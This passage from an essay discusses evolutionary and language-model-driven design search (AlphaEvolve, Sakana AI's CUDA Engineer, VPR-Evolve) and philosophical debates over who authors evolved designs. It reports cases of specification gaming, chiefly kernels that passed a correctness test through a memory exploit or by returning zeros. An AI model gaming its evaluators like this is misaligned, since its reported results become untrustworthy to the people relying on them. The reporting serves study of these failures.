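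Giving no credit without proof is a more general patch than most in the anecdote collection. Sims and Krcah each blocked a trick after seeing it, but an evaluator that requires proof also blocks tricks nobody has thought of, as long as the proof covers everything that matters. This works in geometry because the aim has an exact definition, unlike "jump high."

Mathematicians outside the company had similar trouble. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One candidate program redefined the "length" of a list. A separate language model checked each set-up for known loopholes before the run, but new ones were still common.

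Bäuerle and colleagues also noticed that the mathematicians rarely knew exactly what they wanted at the start. They began with a rough goal, looked at the results, and revised the goal or the scoring, a process the researchers call "intentmaking". One mathematician was trying to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, and found that counting planes gave the search no guidance. A member of the team suggested allowing candidates to miss some edges at a high penalty. Part of the goal came from earlier runs, which complicates the idea that a person sets a goal and the program then meets it.

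### The AI CUDA Engineer and its faulty test

In February 2025 Robert Lange and others at the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models and evolution to write kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train and run neural networks. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard software library. Sakana AI also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which it called a verified dataset in its report.

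A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness check. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", in a statement quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this type. KernelBench is the set of tasks on which Sakana AI had tested its system. A test runs a trusted program to get the right answer, runs the new kernel, and compares the two outputs. If the kernel's output is assigned the memory where the right answer was stored, a kernel that does nothing leaves that answer in place, passes the test, and runs extremely fast.

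Seven months later the company published a fuller correction, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some individual kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast.

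Many of the loopholes were in the tasks and had nothing to do with memory. In some tasks, the correct outputs were very small numbers. If a test tolerates errors of up to 0.01 and every correct output is below 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Lange and colleagues also count removing redundant operations as cheating, although a programmer might welcome it in ordinary code. It is a problem in a benchmark because the speed-up comes from a badly written task and won't carry over to useful ones.

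Their new benchmark tests each kernel from several starting states, with different inputs and more than one way of measuring time. They also used language models to check the code for errors before running it. These checks were right only 73% to 82% of the time, so kernels still had to pass a test on real hardware. On the new benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's.

NASA's engineers had measured the ST5 antenna in a chamber, independently of the simulator used to evolve it. Sakana AI's first figures apparently relied on the same evaluation code that had selected the kernels, so a fault in that code affected both the selection and the published figures. Researchers who use the archive now check it themselves. For each task it compares, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) takes the fastest kernel marked correct and, if that kernel games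 the test or merely calls PyTorch, moves on to the next fastest.

### Rewriting the tools that design chips

AlphaEvolve made a modest start in hardware by removing some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chip. Novikov and colleagues note that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

Newer systems evolve the design software itself. *VPR-Evolve* (Wu, Jafri and colleagues, 2026) evolves VPR, an open-source program that chooses which cells and wires of an FPGA a circuit will use, and produces a separate version of it for each circuit. Thompson's algorithm had evolved those choices directly, as bits. In VPR-Evolve, one language model plans changes to the program, another writes and tests them, and a third selects which to keep by comparing scores. If progress stalls, a fourth searches published papers and open-source code for ideas.

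On the largest of five test circuits, the most effective single change replaced a stepped formula with a smooth bell curve in the code that groups parts of the circuit. The change added six lines and removed six. The circuit's longest signal delay, which limits its speed, fell from 47.91 to 46.65 nanoseconds. Wu and colleagues tested 25 code changes on this circuit, while a conventional program that adjusted VPR's existing settings tried 2,645 combinations and did worse.

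They report that delay fell by up to 9.8% compared with unmodified VPR, but on the circuit with that result, most of the reduction seems to have come from switching to another placement method that VPR already contained. With that method selected, the evolved changes reduced the delay from 13.06 to 12.77 nanoseconds, or about 2%. Their largest reduction in running time, 79.3%, comes from a circuit on which unmodified VPR usually hit its time limit without finishing. The tool is still better than it was, but some of the improvement came from code that people had written before the run began.

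Similar systems now rewrite software for logic synthesis and for routing wires on custom chips. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve on code that computes with encrypted data. One open-source competitor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, as Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced. The person who writes the evaluator may therefore work for a different company from the people who built the model.

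### Variation that is no longer blind

Variation is blind when the chance of a change does not depend on whether the change would help. The variation in Thompson's program was blind because the program flipped bits at random. It tested about 250,000 candidates in 5,000 generations.

A language model bases its edits on the parent program, its score and a description of the goal, as well as on what it learned from code that people wrote to solve similar problems. Novikov and colleagues point out that people had to write mutation operators by hand before such models existed. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, used a smaller model and needed millions.

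The edits are still often wrong, so selection matters. The system did worse when Novikov and colleagues kept giving the model the same starting program instead of building on its better results. Tao writes that selection removes most of the model's mistaken ideas, but that a few of them add useful variety. For the same reason, his team found that adding a cheaper, weaker model sometimes worked better than using only the best one.

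Informed variation also makes it harder to tell where an idea came from. When the known answer to a problem was a Gaussian, or bell curve, AlphaEvolve often guessed one almost immediately. Tao's team had to disguise such problems to make it try anything else.

A harder case involved Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The team looked for small ones in a four-dimensional grid and at first thought that AlphaEvolve had found a substantial improvement, but then discovered that Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already published almost the same construction. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, and Tao says it is unclear whether the system used the paper, found the construction independently, or started from related ideas in the literature.

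Tao is confident that when AlphaEvolve beat the best published result, its answer was not in the training data. The training data may still have contained the ideas behind that answer. Georgiev and colleagues found the system best at problems within reach of existing mathematics, where nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. We credit human mathematicians for combining standard ideas too, but they choose the combination themselves, while an AlphaEvolve user may first see it in the output.

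### Who contributed, and how the papers give credit

One experiment shows what the writer of a prompt can contribute. A Nikodym set in a finite plane is a set of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small, leaving out as many points as possible. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime number, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The team then reran the experiment, adding only the information that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. AlphaEvolve soon found sets that left out nearly that many, and eventually matched the figure. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the first sets would leave out about 94,000 points and the final ones about a million.

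The hint changed the result greatly even though it described no construction, and the person who gave it could do so only because other mathematicians had already proved that such sets exist. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. So a person who writes the same evaluator as an expert, but a less informed prompt, may get a worse result and have a weaker claim to be its author.

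Whoever writes the evaluator decides what counts as success, as in the sofa problem. Most of the final program may come from whoever wrote the starting one. For the largest circuit, VPR-Evolve added only 27 lines to VPR and removed nine. The model's developers made the informed edits possible, though they usually had no particular problem in mind. The people who wrote the training text were even less directly involved, and most of them never knew that their work would be used. Each of these people can help cause the result without controlling, intending or understanding it.

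The papers credit people and programs in different places. Novikov and colleagues write in their abstract that AlphaEvolve developed a search algorithm that found the 48-step method. In their statement of contributions, they write that Marvin Eisenberger and Emilien Dupont used AlphaEvolve to discover the new multiplication algorithms. All 18 authors are human. In the acknowledgements, they thank Tao, Gómez-Serrano and Jordan Ellenberg for suggesting problems and advising on how to formulate them, and the engineers who verified the simplified chip circuit.

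Georgiev and his three co-authors list themselves alphabetically and describe AlphaEvolve as discovering constructions, but they attribute the best results overall to combining human expertise with computing. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a new three-dimensional Nikodym construction that was worse than a random one but gave Tao the idea for a hybrid that beat both. He planned to publish the hybrid separately, with proofs written entirely by people.

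These practices are less contradictory than they look. An author list identifies the people who answer for a paper's claims, and a program cannot answer for them. The list need not identify who first had each idea, and it does not decide who counts as an inventor in patent law. Still, the people whose writing trained the model go uncredited unless somebody recognises their work. Bukh and Chao were cited because the mathematicians noticed the resemblance. VPR-Evolve's records are better in one respect, since its library of borrowed ideas and its log of changes can show which published source the system consulted, though not what the model had already learned in training.

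Descriptions of AlphaEvolve's role vary even within Google. Bäuerle and colleagues compare it to a scientific instrument that users have to calibrate. The title of Google Research's *AI as a research partner* gives it a more equal role. The instrument comparison fits the way users repeatedly adjust evaluators, but unlike an instrument, AlphaEvolve proposes ideas, which its users may later find in someone else's paper.

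### What the teams fixed, and what they did with the results

AlphaEvolve's users chose the evaluator, the starting program and the prompt, and often revised all three between runs. They expected better constructions or faster code. Tao was not surprised that candidates exploited weak evaluators, but he and his colleagues found it curious that one sentence about what was possible made such a difference. They published their successes and failures together. Google deployed the scheduling rule in its data centres.

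Sakana AI's team chose the tasks, the models and the test, and expected large speed-ups. After the team published its figures, outsiders found that some kernels had bypassed the test. The team then withdrew part of the claim and built a stricter benchmark.

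## Whether everything in the result came from the programmer

Some of the ideas in an AlphaEvolve result may come from people whose writing was used to train its language models. But according to an older argument, a computer can return only what its programmer put into it, so everything in an evolved design must have come from the programmer. On this view, Thompson unknowingly designed his evolved tone discriminator.

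### Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of the argument in 1843, in *Notes by the Translator*, which accompanied her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage designed this programmable mechanical computer but never completed it. To discourage exaggerated ideas of its powers, Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform".

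Lovelace still allowed for results that nobody knew in advance. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only extend tables from starting values that a person had already worked out, but the Analytical Engine needed just the right sequence of operations and some numbers to apply them to. Lovelace thought this might make it enormously valuable. In one published list of about 295 coefficients for the moon's motion, for example, different astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only 101, and the engine would remove the errors of calculation. She also imagined inventing formulas arbitrarily and running them to get results "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little from this beyond amusement. An evolutionary algorithm does something similar but adds a test that picks out the useful results.

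The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was a checkers program that chose moves by giving numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and adjusted the weights using its record of wins and losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. He granted that people can probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but warned that this might take much longer than the machine takes to act.

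Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives an extract in which he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He says anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

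Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than it seems. Wiener never suggested that the program broke Samuel's rules. Samuel put in the features and a method for adjusting their weights, and the program arrived at the final weights by applying that method to games. If "put in" covers everything that follows from a programmer's rules, he put in the weights too. But he did not choose them or know them beforehand, and Wiener argued that they could be better than the programmer's own judgement.

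### Turing on surprise

Alan Turing (1950) considered a version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he worked out what to expect hastily or not at all. He thought the objection falsely assumed that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

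Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same creative act whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. That is a fair reply, but being surprised by a result does not settle who is responsible for it. Someone who adds up a column of figures may be surprised to find a mistake of their own. Turing did show that programmers can write rules without knowing what the rules imply.

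### Specifying an answer and specifying a test

In the same paper, Turing compares random and systematic searches using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who counts up from 51 reaches the answer on the thirty-first try, with 81, whose digits add up to 9.

Suppose one program tries each number in turn and prints the first that meets a condition. That number is 81, and a second program just prints 81. The output follows from the code in both cases, but only the second programmer needed to know the answer. The first specified a test for the answer and left the computer to find it.

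Lovelace and Samuel give good reasons to think that a program's output follows from its instructions and data. This is true even of an evolutionary algorithm run entirely in software, once someone fixes the starting value of its random number generator. The claim that the programmer put the design in is stronger, because it implies that the programmer already had at least part of the design and wrote it into the code. This stronger claim does not follow from the first. Sims's work produced the falling towers, and the work of the testers at Lincoln Laboratory produced the sorting program that returned an empty list, but they did not come up with these designs themselves.

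The argument could also rule out originality in people. Turing asked who can be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Samuel avoids this conclusion in his reply to Wiener by treating will as something that people have and machines lack. The question here doesn't depend on that dispute, because a result can come from somewhere other than the programmer without coming from a creative machine, as the answer to Turing's puzzle came from arithmetic.

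Some scoring rules are nearly as explicit as the instruction to print 81, because the programmer wrote the answer into them. The rule for the 20-bit string is one example. Another comes from *The Blind Watchmaker*, in which Dawkins described a program that bred random letters into the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" by favouring strings that resembled it. He warned that the program was misleading as a model of evolution, because natural selection has no distant target to compare creatures with.

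### Active information

William Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed a way to measure how much help a search receives. Let p be the probability that a blind search succeeds, and q the probability that the assisted search succeeds with the same number of guesses. Then

difficulty without help = −log₂ p

difficulty with help = −log₂ q

active information = log₂(q/p)

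Dembski and Marks call the first two quantities endogenous and exogenous information. Active information is the difference between them, and each bit means the help has doubled the chance of success.

They illustrate this with a lock that has five wheels numbered 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations, so eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Someone told that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to consider, so the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. This is 32 times better, so the tip is worth 5 bits. A false tip can make the measure negative, because it directs the guesses away from the right combination.

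For the 20-bit string, 1,000 different blind guesses have a 1,000 in 1,048,576 chance of finding it, or about 0.00095. A program that flips one random bit at a time and keeps improvements is almost certain to find it within 1,000 attempts. The active information is therefore about log₂(1/0.00095), or 10 bits.

The result depends on how many guesses the user allows:

| Guesses allowed | Blind success | Assisted success | Active information |
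|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 10.0 bits |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 3.4 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 100% | almost 100% | 0 bits |

The program and the scoring rule are the same in every row, so active information measures how much the help matters for a given amount of searching, not how much knowledge the code contains. It also depends on the baseline. Dembski and Marks often compare a whole search with a single blind guess, which would give about 20 bits here, but almost 10 of those would come from guessing 1,000 times.

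The size of the target also matters. Suppose the user would accept any string with at least sixteen ones. There are 6,196 of these, and 1,000 random guesses find one about 99.7% of the time, so the active information is close to zero. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, quotes a more general result from the researcher Thomas English. A search of 916 random candidates has a 99.99% chance of finding one better than 99% of all the possibilities, however many there are.

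In the original 20-bit problem, the help clearly comes from the scoring rule, because the person who wrote it knew the target string and built it in. Dembski and Marks compare selection to a children's game in which someone who knows where an object is hidden calls out "warmer" or "colder". The same bit-flipping program would find any other target just as quickly if the score rewarded that string instead, so only the score directs it to this one.

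Dembski and Marks draw the same conclusion about evolutionary search in general. They write that the information comes from "the action of the programmer" and that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creators of new information.

### Where the measure came from, and its critics

Active information comes from the debate over intelligent design, the claim that living things bear the marks of an intelligent designer. The 2009 paper appeared in an engineering journal, and Dembski, one of the best-known advocates of intelligent design, presented it as support for that claim in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009). He still holds that the information in a search is only redistributed from existing sources, according to ID the Future's podcast *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026). The formula's origin does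 not make it wrong, since it only compares two probabilities. But the step from "the search had help" to "an intelligent person supplied the help" is important to the case for intelligent design and needs its own argument.

Dembski had earlier relied on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The basic theorem says that, averaged over all possible scoring functions, no search method does better than blind search. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, explains it with a shuffled deck of cards spread face down. If you are looking for the ace of spades, no order of turning over the cards is better than any other. Dembski argued in a 2002 book that evolution, too, can do no better than blind search unless somebody has arranged the fitness function to suit it.

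Häggström replied that the average treats every possible assignment of scores as equally likely, so one candidate's score can't be used to predict the scores of similar candidates. In living things, by contrast, changing a single letter of a healthy animal's DNA will very likely produce another healthy animal. If scores were assigned at random, the changed DNA would be no more likely to work than a completely random sequence. This clustering of good candidates allows a search by small changes to work. Häggström sees no need for a designer to explain it, because similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature.

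Häggström's paper was about the 2002 argument, not active information, but he also replied directly to Dembski and Marks. The Panda's Thumb post *Häggström* (2007) announced that reply under the heading "Uniform distribution is a model assumption". The same point applies to their baseline, which gives every candidate an equal chance. Dembski and Marks justify this with an old principle that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when you know nothing about them. The principle is a reasonable description of a searcher's ignorance, but it doesn't show that the world would be randomly ordered unless somebody had arranged it.

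Wesley Elsberry and the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit had examined Dembski's earlier measure, complex specified information, and found no good reason to accept his claim that evolutionary computation cannot generate it. In The Panda's Thumb's *Antievolution Objections to Evolutionary Computation* (2006), Elsberry points out that people usually use evolutionary algorithms to solve one particular problem, not to do well on every possible scoring function. A theorem about average performance across all such functions therefore has little bearing on that problem.

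These replies are a convincing defence of evolutionary biology, but they don't fully answer the question about programmers. A person writes the scoring rule in an evolutionary algorithm, whereas nobody has to write one for natural selection. The mathematician Ronald Meester rejects intelligent design and agrees with Häggström about biology, but he argued in 2009 that simulations are different. If a simulation reaches a very special target, he wrote, the programmer must have tailored the search to the scoring rule with the goal in mind.

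Meester's example is a search for the word YES that gives 1 point if the first letter is right, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. If a guess scores 5, its first and third letters are correct, so the program keeps them and tries a new second letter. In his view, nobody should say that the program found YES by itself. He draws the same conclusion about a 2003 experiment with Avida, in which digital organisms evolved to perform complicated logical operations that the researchers had chosen to reward. Some solutions were unexpected, but he does not think this matters, because even his three-letter search takes an unpredictable route to its target.

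Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman, in *Simulation of biological evolution under attack, but not really*, object that Meester uses "teleological" (directed at a goal) inconsistently, and that a Darwinian process is still Darwinian when it is simulated. The YES example also has a problem, because the programmer has already written down the word to be matched, so knowing the goal is the same as knowing the solution. The Avida researchers knew which operations they wanted, but this is different from knowing a program that performs them.

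Meester also exaggerates how closely a search must fit its target. Thompson used a nearly standard genetic algorithm, with the same crossover probability that Mitchell's textbook suggests for a problem scored by counting ones. The algorithm could work on two such different problems because small changes often have small effects in both. Most of Thompson's tailoring went into the scoring rule.

### Help from the world

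Active information also cannot distinguish an engineer's knowledge from regularities in the world. Suppose an electrician has twenty coils placed so that each affects a magnetic sensor equally. The supplier wound some clockwise and others anticlockwise without marking which. Each coil has a switch that reverses its current, and she wants all the coils to push the field in the same direction. She flips one switch at random, keeps the change if the sensor's reading rises, and repeats until no flip raises it.

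This is the 20-bit problem again, except that nobody knows the target. Her chance of success with 1,000 tries is almost 100%, the blind chance is still about 0.1%, and the active information is again 10 bits. It would also be 10 bits if she had wound the coils herself and programmed a computer to compare each setting with her notes. The formula uses only the two success rates, which don't depend on whether the help came from her notes or from the coils.

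Dembski and Marks could reply that the electrician did contribute knowledge. They count information about a problem's structure as well as about the answer's location, and one of their examples is listening to a lock's tumblers. She knew that the reading would rise as more coils lined up, and she chose a method that used this. But that knowledge would have been equally useful whichever of the 1,048,576 possible settings was right, so she still had to learn the right one from the coils.

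Thompson's case is more like hers than like counting ones. His scoring rule rewarded different average voltages during two tones and did not specify a circuit. No one could have worked out the final circuit from the rule, the program and the encoding alone, because its behaviour depended on the silicon. Even the weaker claim that the output follows from the input is true here only if the input includes the chip and its surroundings.

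Samuel had made an exception for malfunctions, which he thought infrequent. A digital engineer would have called some of the voltages in Thompson's experiment faults, but they affected the scores, so selection could build on them.

Turing noted in his paper that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. He imagined a child learning a poem by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. In Thompson's experiment, ranking 50 candidates could convey at most about 214 bits per generation (log₂ of the number of possible orders). Over 5,000 generations the limit is about a million bits, far more than the 1,800 needed to specify a circuit. But unlike the teacher, who knows the poem, Thompson did not know the circuit, and the rankings depended on measurements of what the chip did.

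Nobody can calculate the active information in Thompson's experiment, because nobody knows what fraction of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings would have worked. If it were one in 2¹⁰⁰, then 250,000 blind guesses would have a chance of about one in 2⁸² of finding a working string, and a search certain to succeed would have 82 bits of active information. Some of those bits would come from Thompson's changes to the scoring rule and the rest from the way the chip responded to small changes in its configuration, but the formula gives only the total.

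A person who writes a more detailed scoring rule can supply more of the design. Toffoli's camera engineer, for example, had to put in much of what makes a camera. But a rule can also specify exactly what a design must do while containing very little about how to do it. Toffoli observes that people who hire an engineering studio pay for the match between the product and their stated needs, not for the information the product contains. The client can describe those needs precisely without supplying the design.

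## Whether an author must intend the design: the cases compared

When a client hires an engineering studio, somebody at the studio designs the product, but in an automatic evolutionary run nobody works out the design. The person who wrote the scoring rule may be the only one who wanted the result. Some philosophers hold that a thing's author is the person who intended to make it. Whether this view makes Thompson or the ST5 engineers authors depends on how detailed the intention has to be.

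### How much a maker has to have in mind

The philosopher Risto Hilpinen argued in "Authors and Artifacts" (1993) that an object is an artifact if and only if it has an author, and he restated the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999). A tailor who makes a coat also produces scraps of cloth. Both come from deliberate work, but the tailor meant to make only the coat, so only the coat is an artifact in the strict sense.

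Hilpinen sets three conditions:

- Dependence: the object's existence and some of its properties depend on the author's intention to make a certain kind of thing.
- Success: the object fits at least one description in that intention that says what kind of thing it is, such as "chair" or "painting". ("Red thing" won't do, because nobody can say how many red things there are in a room.)
- Acceptance: the author accepts the object as fitting such a description.

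These conditions require an author's intention to include very little detail. Lohn's team intended to make an antenna, got one and accepted it, so they are its authors even though none of them had pictured its shape. Thompson qualifies too, since he wanted a circuit that distinguishes two tones.

Every object has many more properties than its maker had in mind. But Hilpinen also separates the properties that matter for an object's purpose, such as a hammer's weight, from those that usually don't, such as its colour. A maker's intention includes the properties the maker regards as important for the purpose. Evolved designs are unusual in this respect. The antenna works because of its bends, so they matter as a hammer's weight does, yet nobody on the team had them in mind before the run.

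Hilpinen can allow for this because he thinks authorship comes in degrees. He borrows an example from the 13th-century philosopher Bonaventure, who distinguished four ways of making a book. A scribe copies a text, a compiler combines other people's texts, a commentator adds explanations to someone else's text, and an author writes mainly his own. Hilpinen considers the scribe an author of the physical copy, but barely or not at all an author of the words. So a person can be the author of a thing under one description and hardly its author under another.

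Hilpinen also lets an author's intentions change during the work, and counts the final ones. Dawkins hoped for trees and ended up breeding insects, and Stanley switched from alien faces to a car. By the time they finished, each meant to make what he made. Someone who reads the result of an automatic run after it ends can also form a new intention, but too late to guide the work. The ST5 engineers fall between these cases, since they changed the encoding and the score between runs.

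In *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), Amie Thomasson sets a stricter condition. To make a thing of a certain kind, a person must have a substantive idea of what such things are, try to give the object the relevant features, and largely succeed. In her example, someone who claims to be making a "whitzool" but can explain the word only by saying "one of these" is just messing around. Since the maker need only largely succeed, poor work still counts. A potter whose cup has a gap in the base has made a bad cup, but one whose clay flies off the wheel has not made a cup at all.

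Thomasson allows the relevant features to be purely functional. The ST5 requirements set a minimum gain for each range of angles, which is a more substantive idea of an antenna than most people have of a cup. She also doesn't require a complete plan at the start, as long as the maker at some stage forms an idea definite enough to judge the product by. People who never touch the object can also be its makers, including those who design manufacturing machinery and customers who order goods under a quite specific description.

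A fitness function is much like such an order. On Thomasson's theory, then, Toffoli's client could count as a maker despite supplying none of the design. This is less strange than it sounds, because she is explaining what makes something a cup or an antenna, which doesn't require deciding who deserves credit for its shape.

Deborah Johnson (2006), writing about moral responsibility in *Computer systems*, argues that computer systems carry their designers' intentions because designers build them to respond to inputs in certain ways. This holds even if the programmer did not specify every output. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

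Johnson then imagines a program that looks for vulnerable computers on the internet, infects them with a worm, and learns better methods as it goes. After a while its designer may not know exactly how it works. She thinks this makes no difference, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn". In her view, designers who don't know what their program will do are taking a risk.

Her argument is persuasive about blame, but the quoted phrase has the same double meaning as Samuel's "put in", so it doesn't show that Thompson had worked out his final circuit.

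### Programmers who lose control

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the designer's ignorance. He holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

Matthias describes programmers losing control over their programs in stages. A traditional programmer writes every statement and can explain each one. Someone who trains a neural network chooses its structure but cannot read what it has learned. With a genetic algorithm, the programmer can at least define the symbols in the genotype and what they mean. In genetic programming, Matthias says, even this control disappears, because the result is itself a program. He concludes that the programmer has changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

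Matthias exaggerates the last step. Koza chose the building blocks for his controllers and knew what each one did. He also chose the fitness function, which Matthias leaves out of his list of what the programmer still controls. Koza gave up control of the details, but he still decided what kinds of controller could appear and what standard they had to meet.

Matthias's best examples are machines that continue to learn while people use them. He imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed since the sale. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for that particular failure, and calls such cases a responsibility gap. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024)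 defines the gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear.

Most designs in the seven cases had stopped changing before anyone relied on them. The ST5 engineers could not control which shape the program would find, but they could test it and refuse to fly it. If the antenna had failed in orbit, Matthias's argument would have given them little excuse, though it does count against calling them the shape's authors.

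Whether ignorance excuses a designer depends largely on whether the designer could have found out. Sakana AI could have discovered that some of its kernels bypassed the test, since an outsider found this by examining them. Johnson's view fits that case better, while Matthias's fits the elevator better, at least if the manufacturer had warned the buyer about the risks.

### Results that the designer cannot explain

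In the Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) complain in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that this encourages programmers to use tricks. They propose the Lovelace Test, named after Ada Lovelace, as a different way to test whether a machine has a mind. Roughly, a program passes if its human designer cannot account for how it produced its output.

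An output can surprise the designer and still fail this test if the designer can explain it afterwards. Robert Marks, who wrote the paper on active information with Dembski, explains in a book extract on Mind Matters that programs often give unexpected results. Bringsjord told Marks in a 2020 Mind Matters interview that the right sort of novel would get his attention, but he would first have to make sure that nobody had stored passages in the program from a writer he didn't know well. Tao's team had a similar problem with AlphaEvolve's Kakeya set, which closely resembled a published construction they had not known about.

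Bringsjord and his colleagues devised their test to find out whether machines have minds, but it also suggests a rule that the result belongs to the designer as long as the designer can explain it. For an evolved design, this could mean explaining how the program arrived at the design, by listing the parents, mutations and scores, or explaining how the design does its job.

Anyone with the program and the same random numbers can repeat a run that took place entirely in software and follow every step. In this sense the designer can always account for the result of such a run, although it would still be hard to say why AlphaEvolve's language model proposed a particular edit. If the test is about how the design works, Thompson's circuit passes, because nobody knows what keeps time in it.

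It would be odd to conclude from this that the genetic algorithm or the chip was the author. Thompson and Layzell couldn't explain an effect in the silicon. If somebody identified that effect next year, the circuit would no longer pass the test, but its history would be the same. A later explanation cannot make Thompson the circuit's author if he wasn't its author in 1996. Nor does the lack of one prove that he wasn't, since bakers can make bread without knowing what the salt does. Being able to explain a result may be good evidence that someone designed it, but it isn't what makes them its designer.

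### What a thing is for

The engineer's claim to be the author of the task looks safer, but Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, questions how much it settles. He calls the inventor "just another user", who often knows more than other users about what a device is for but doesn't have the final say. Someone may set out to make a new kind of alarm clock and produce something that is at best a new kind of paperweight. Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann might have disowned word processing as a use of computers, but computers are very good at it. Dennett doesn't give current users the final say either, since they can be mistaken and uses change.

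Dennett works out what a puzzling object is for by considering what it would do well. The Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets' motions, since its gears would have made it a good one. Biologists reason about organisms in much the same way. An organism's parts can have a purpose that nobody ever thought of, which Dennett calls a free-floating rationale.

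This idea fits evolved designs. The grey cells in Thompson's circuit adjust delays in nearby wires, and in Dennett's sense that is what they are for, although Thompson never decided they should do it.

Dennett adds that we can often judge an artifact's function more reliably if we ignore the record of its research and development. His advice concerns what a thing is for. Thompson and Layzell were trying to find out how their circuit worked, and ignoring its history would have been a mistake, because their most useful clue about timekeeping came from one of the circuit's ancestors.

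Inventors can still be authors even if Dennett is right. If someone builds a lobster trap and a neighbour grows flowers in it, the first person still made it, but can't decide for everyone, forever, that it is only a lobster trap. Dennett's argument therefore limits what being the author of a task can settle, but leaves open who made the design.

### Human designers often work this way too

An obvious reply to these doubts is that human designers also discover things by accident, leave work to others and fail to understand what they have made. If any of this ruled out authorship, few things would have authors.

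The chemist Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong glue when he produced a weak one that could be peeled off and reused. Years later Art Fry put it on paper and made the first Post-it notes. We still credit Silver with the glue, even though it wasn't the one he wanted. Design can look evolutionary over longer periods too. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, describes a theory by the historian George Basalla, who likens the way people choose which artifacts to use and reproduce to the breeding of plants and animals.

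Basalla thinks that people's conscious choices usually produce the new variants as well as select among them. This limits the comparison with Thompson's experiment, where the variants came from random changes to bits, so none had its own inventor.

Delegation is common in art. *Complete artworks without authors* discusses prints that an artist makes with the help of a "mere contributor". The contributor's intentions affect the print, but on the account it describes, they stand in for the author's, and ultimate responsibility traces back to the author alone. A genetic algorithm has no intentions that could stand in for anyone's. We can credit a structural engineer with the steelwork an architect leaves to them, but there was no second person to credit with the bends that Lohn's team left to a program.

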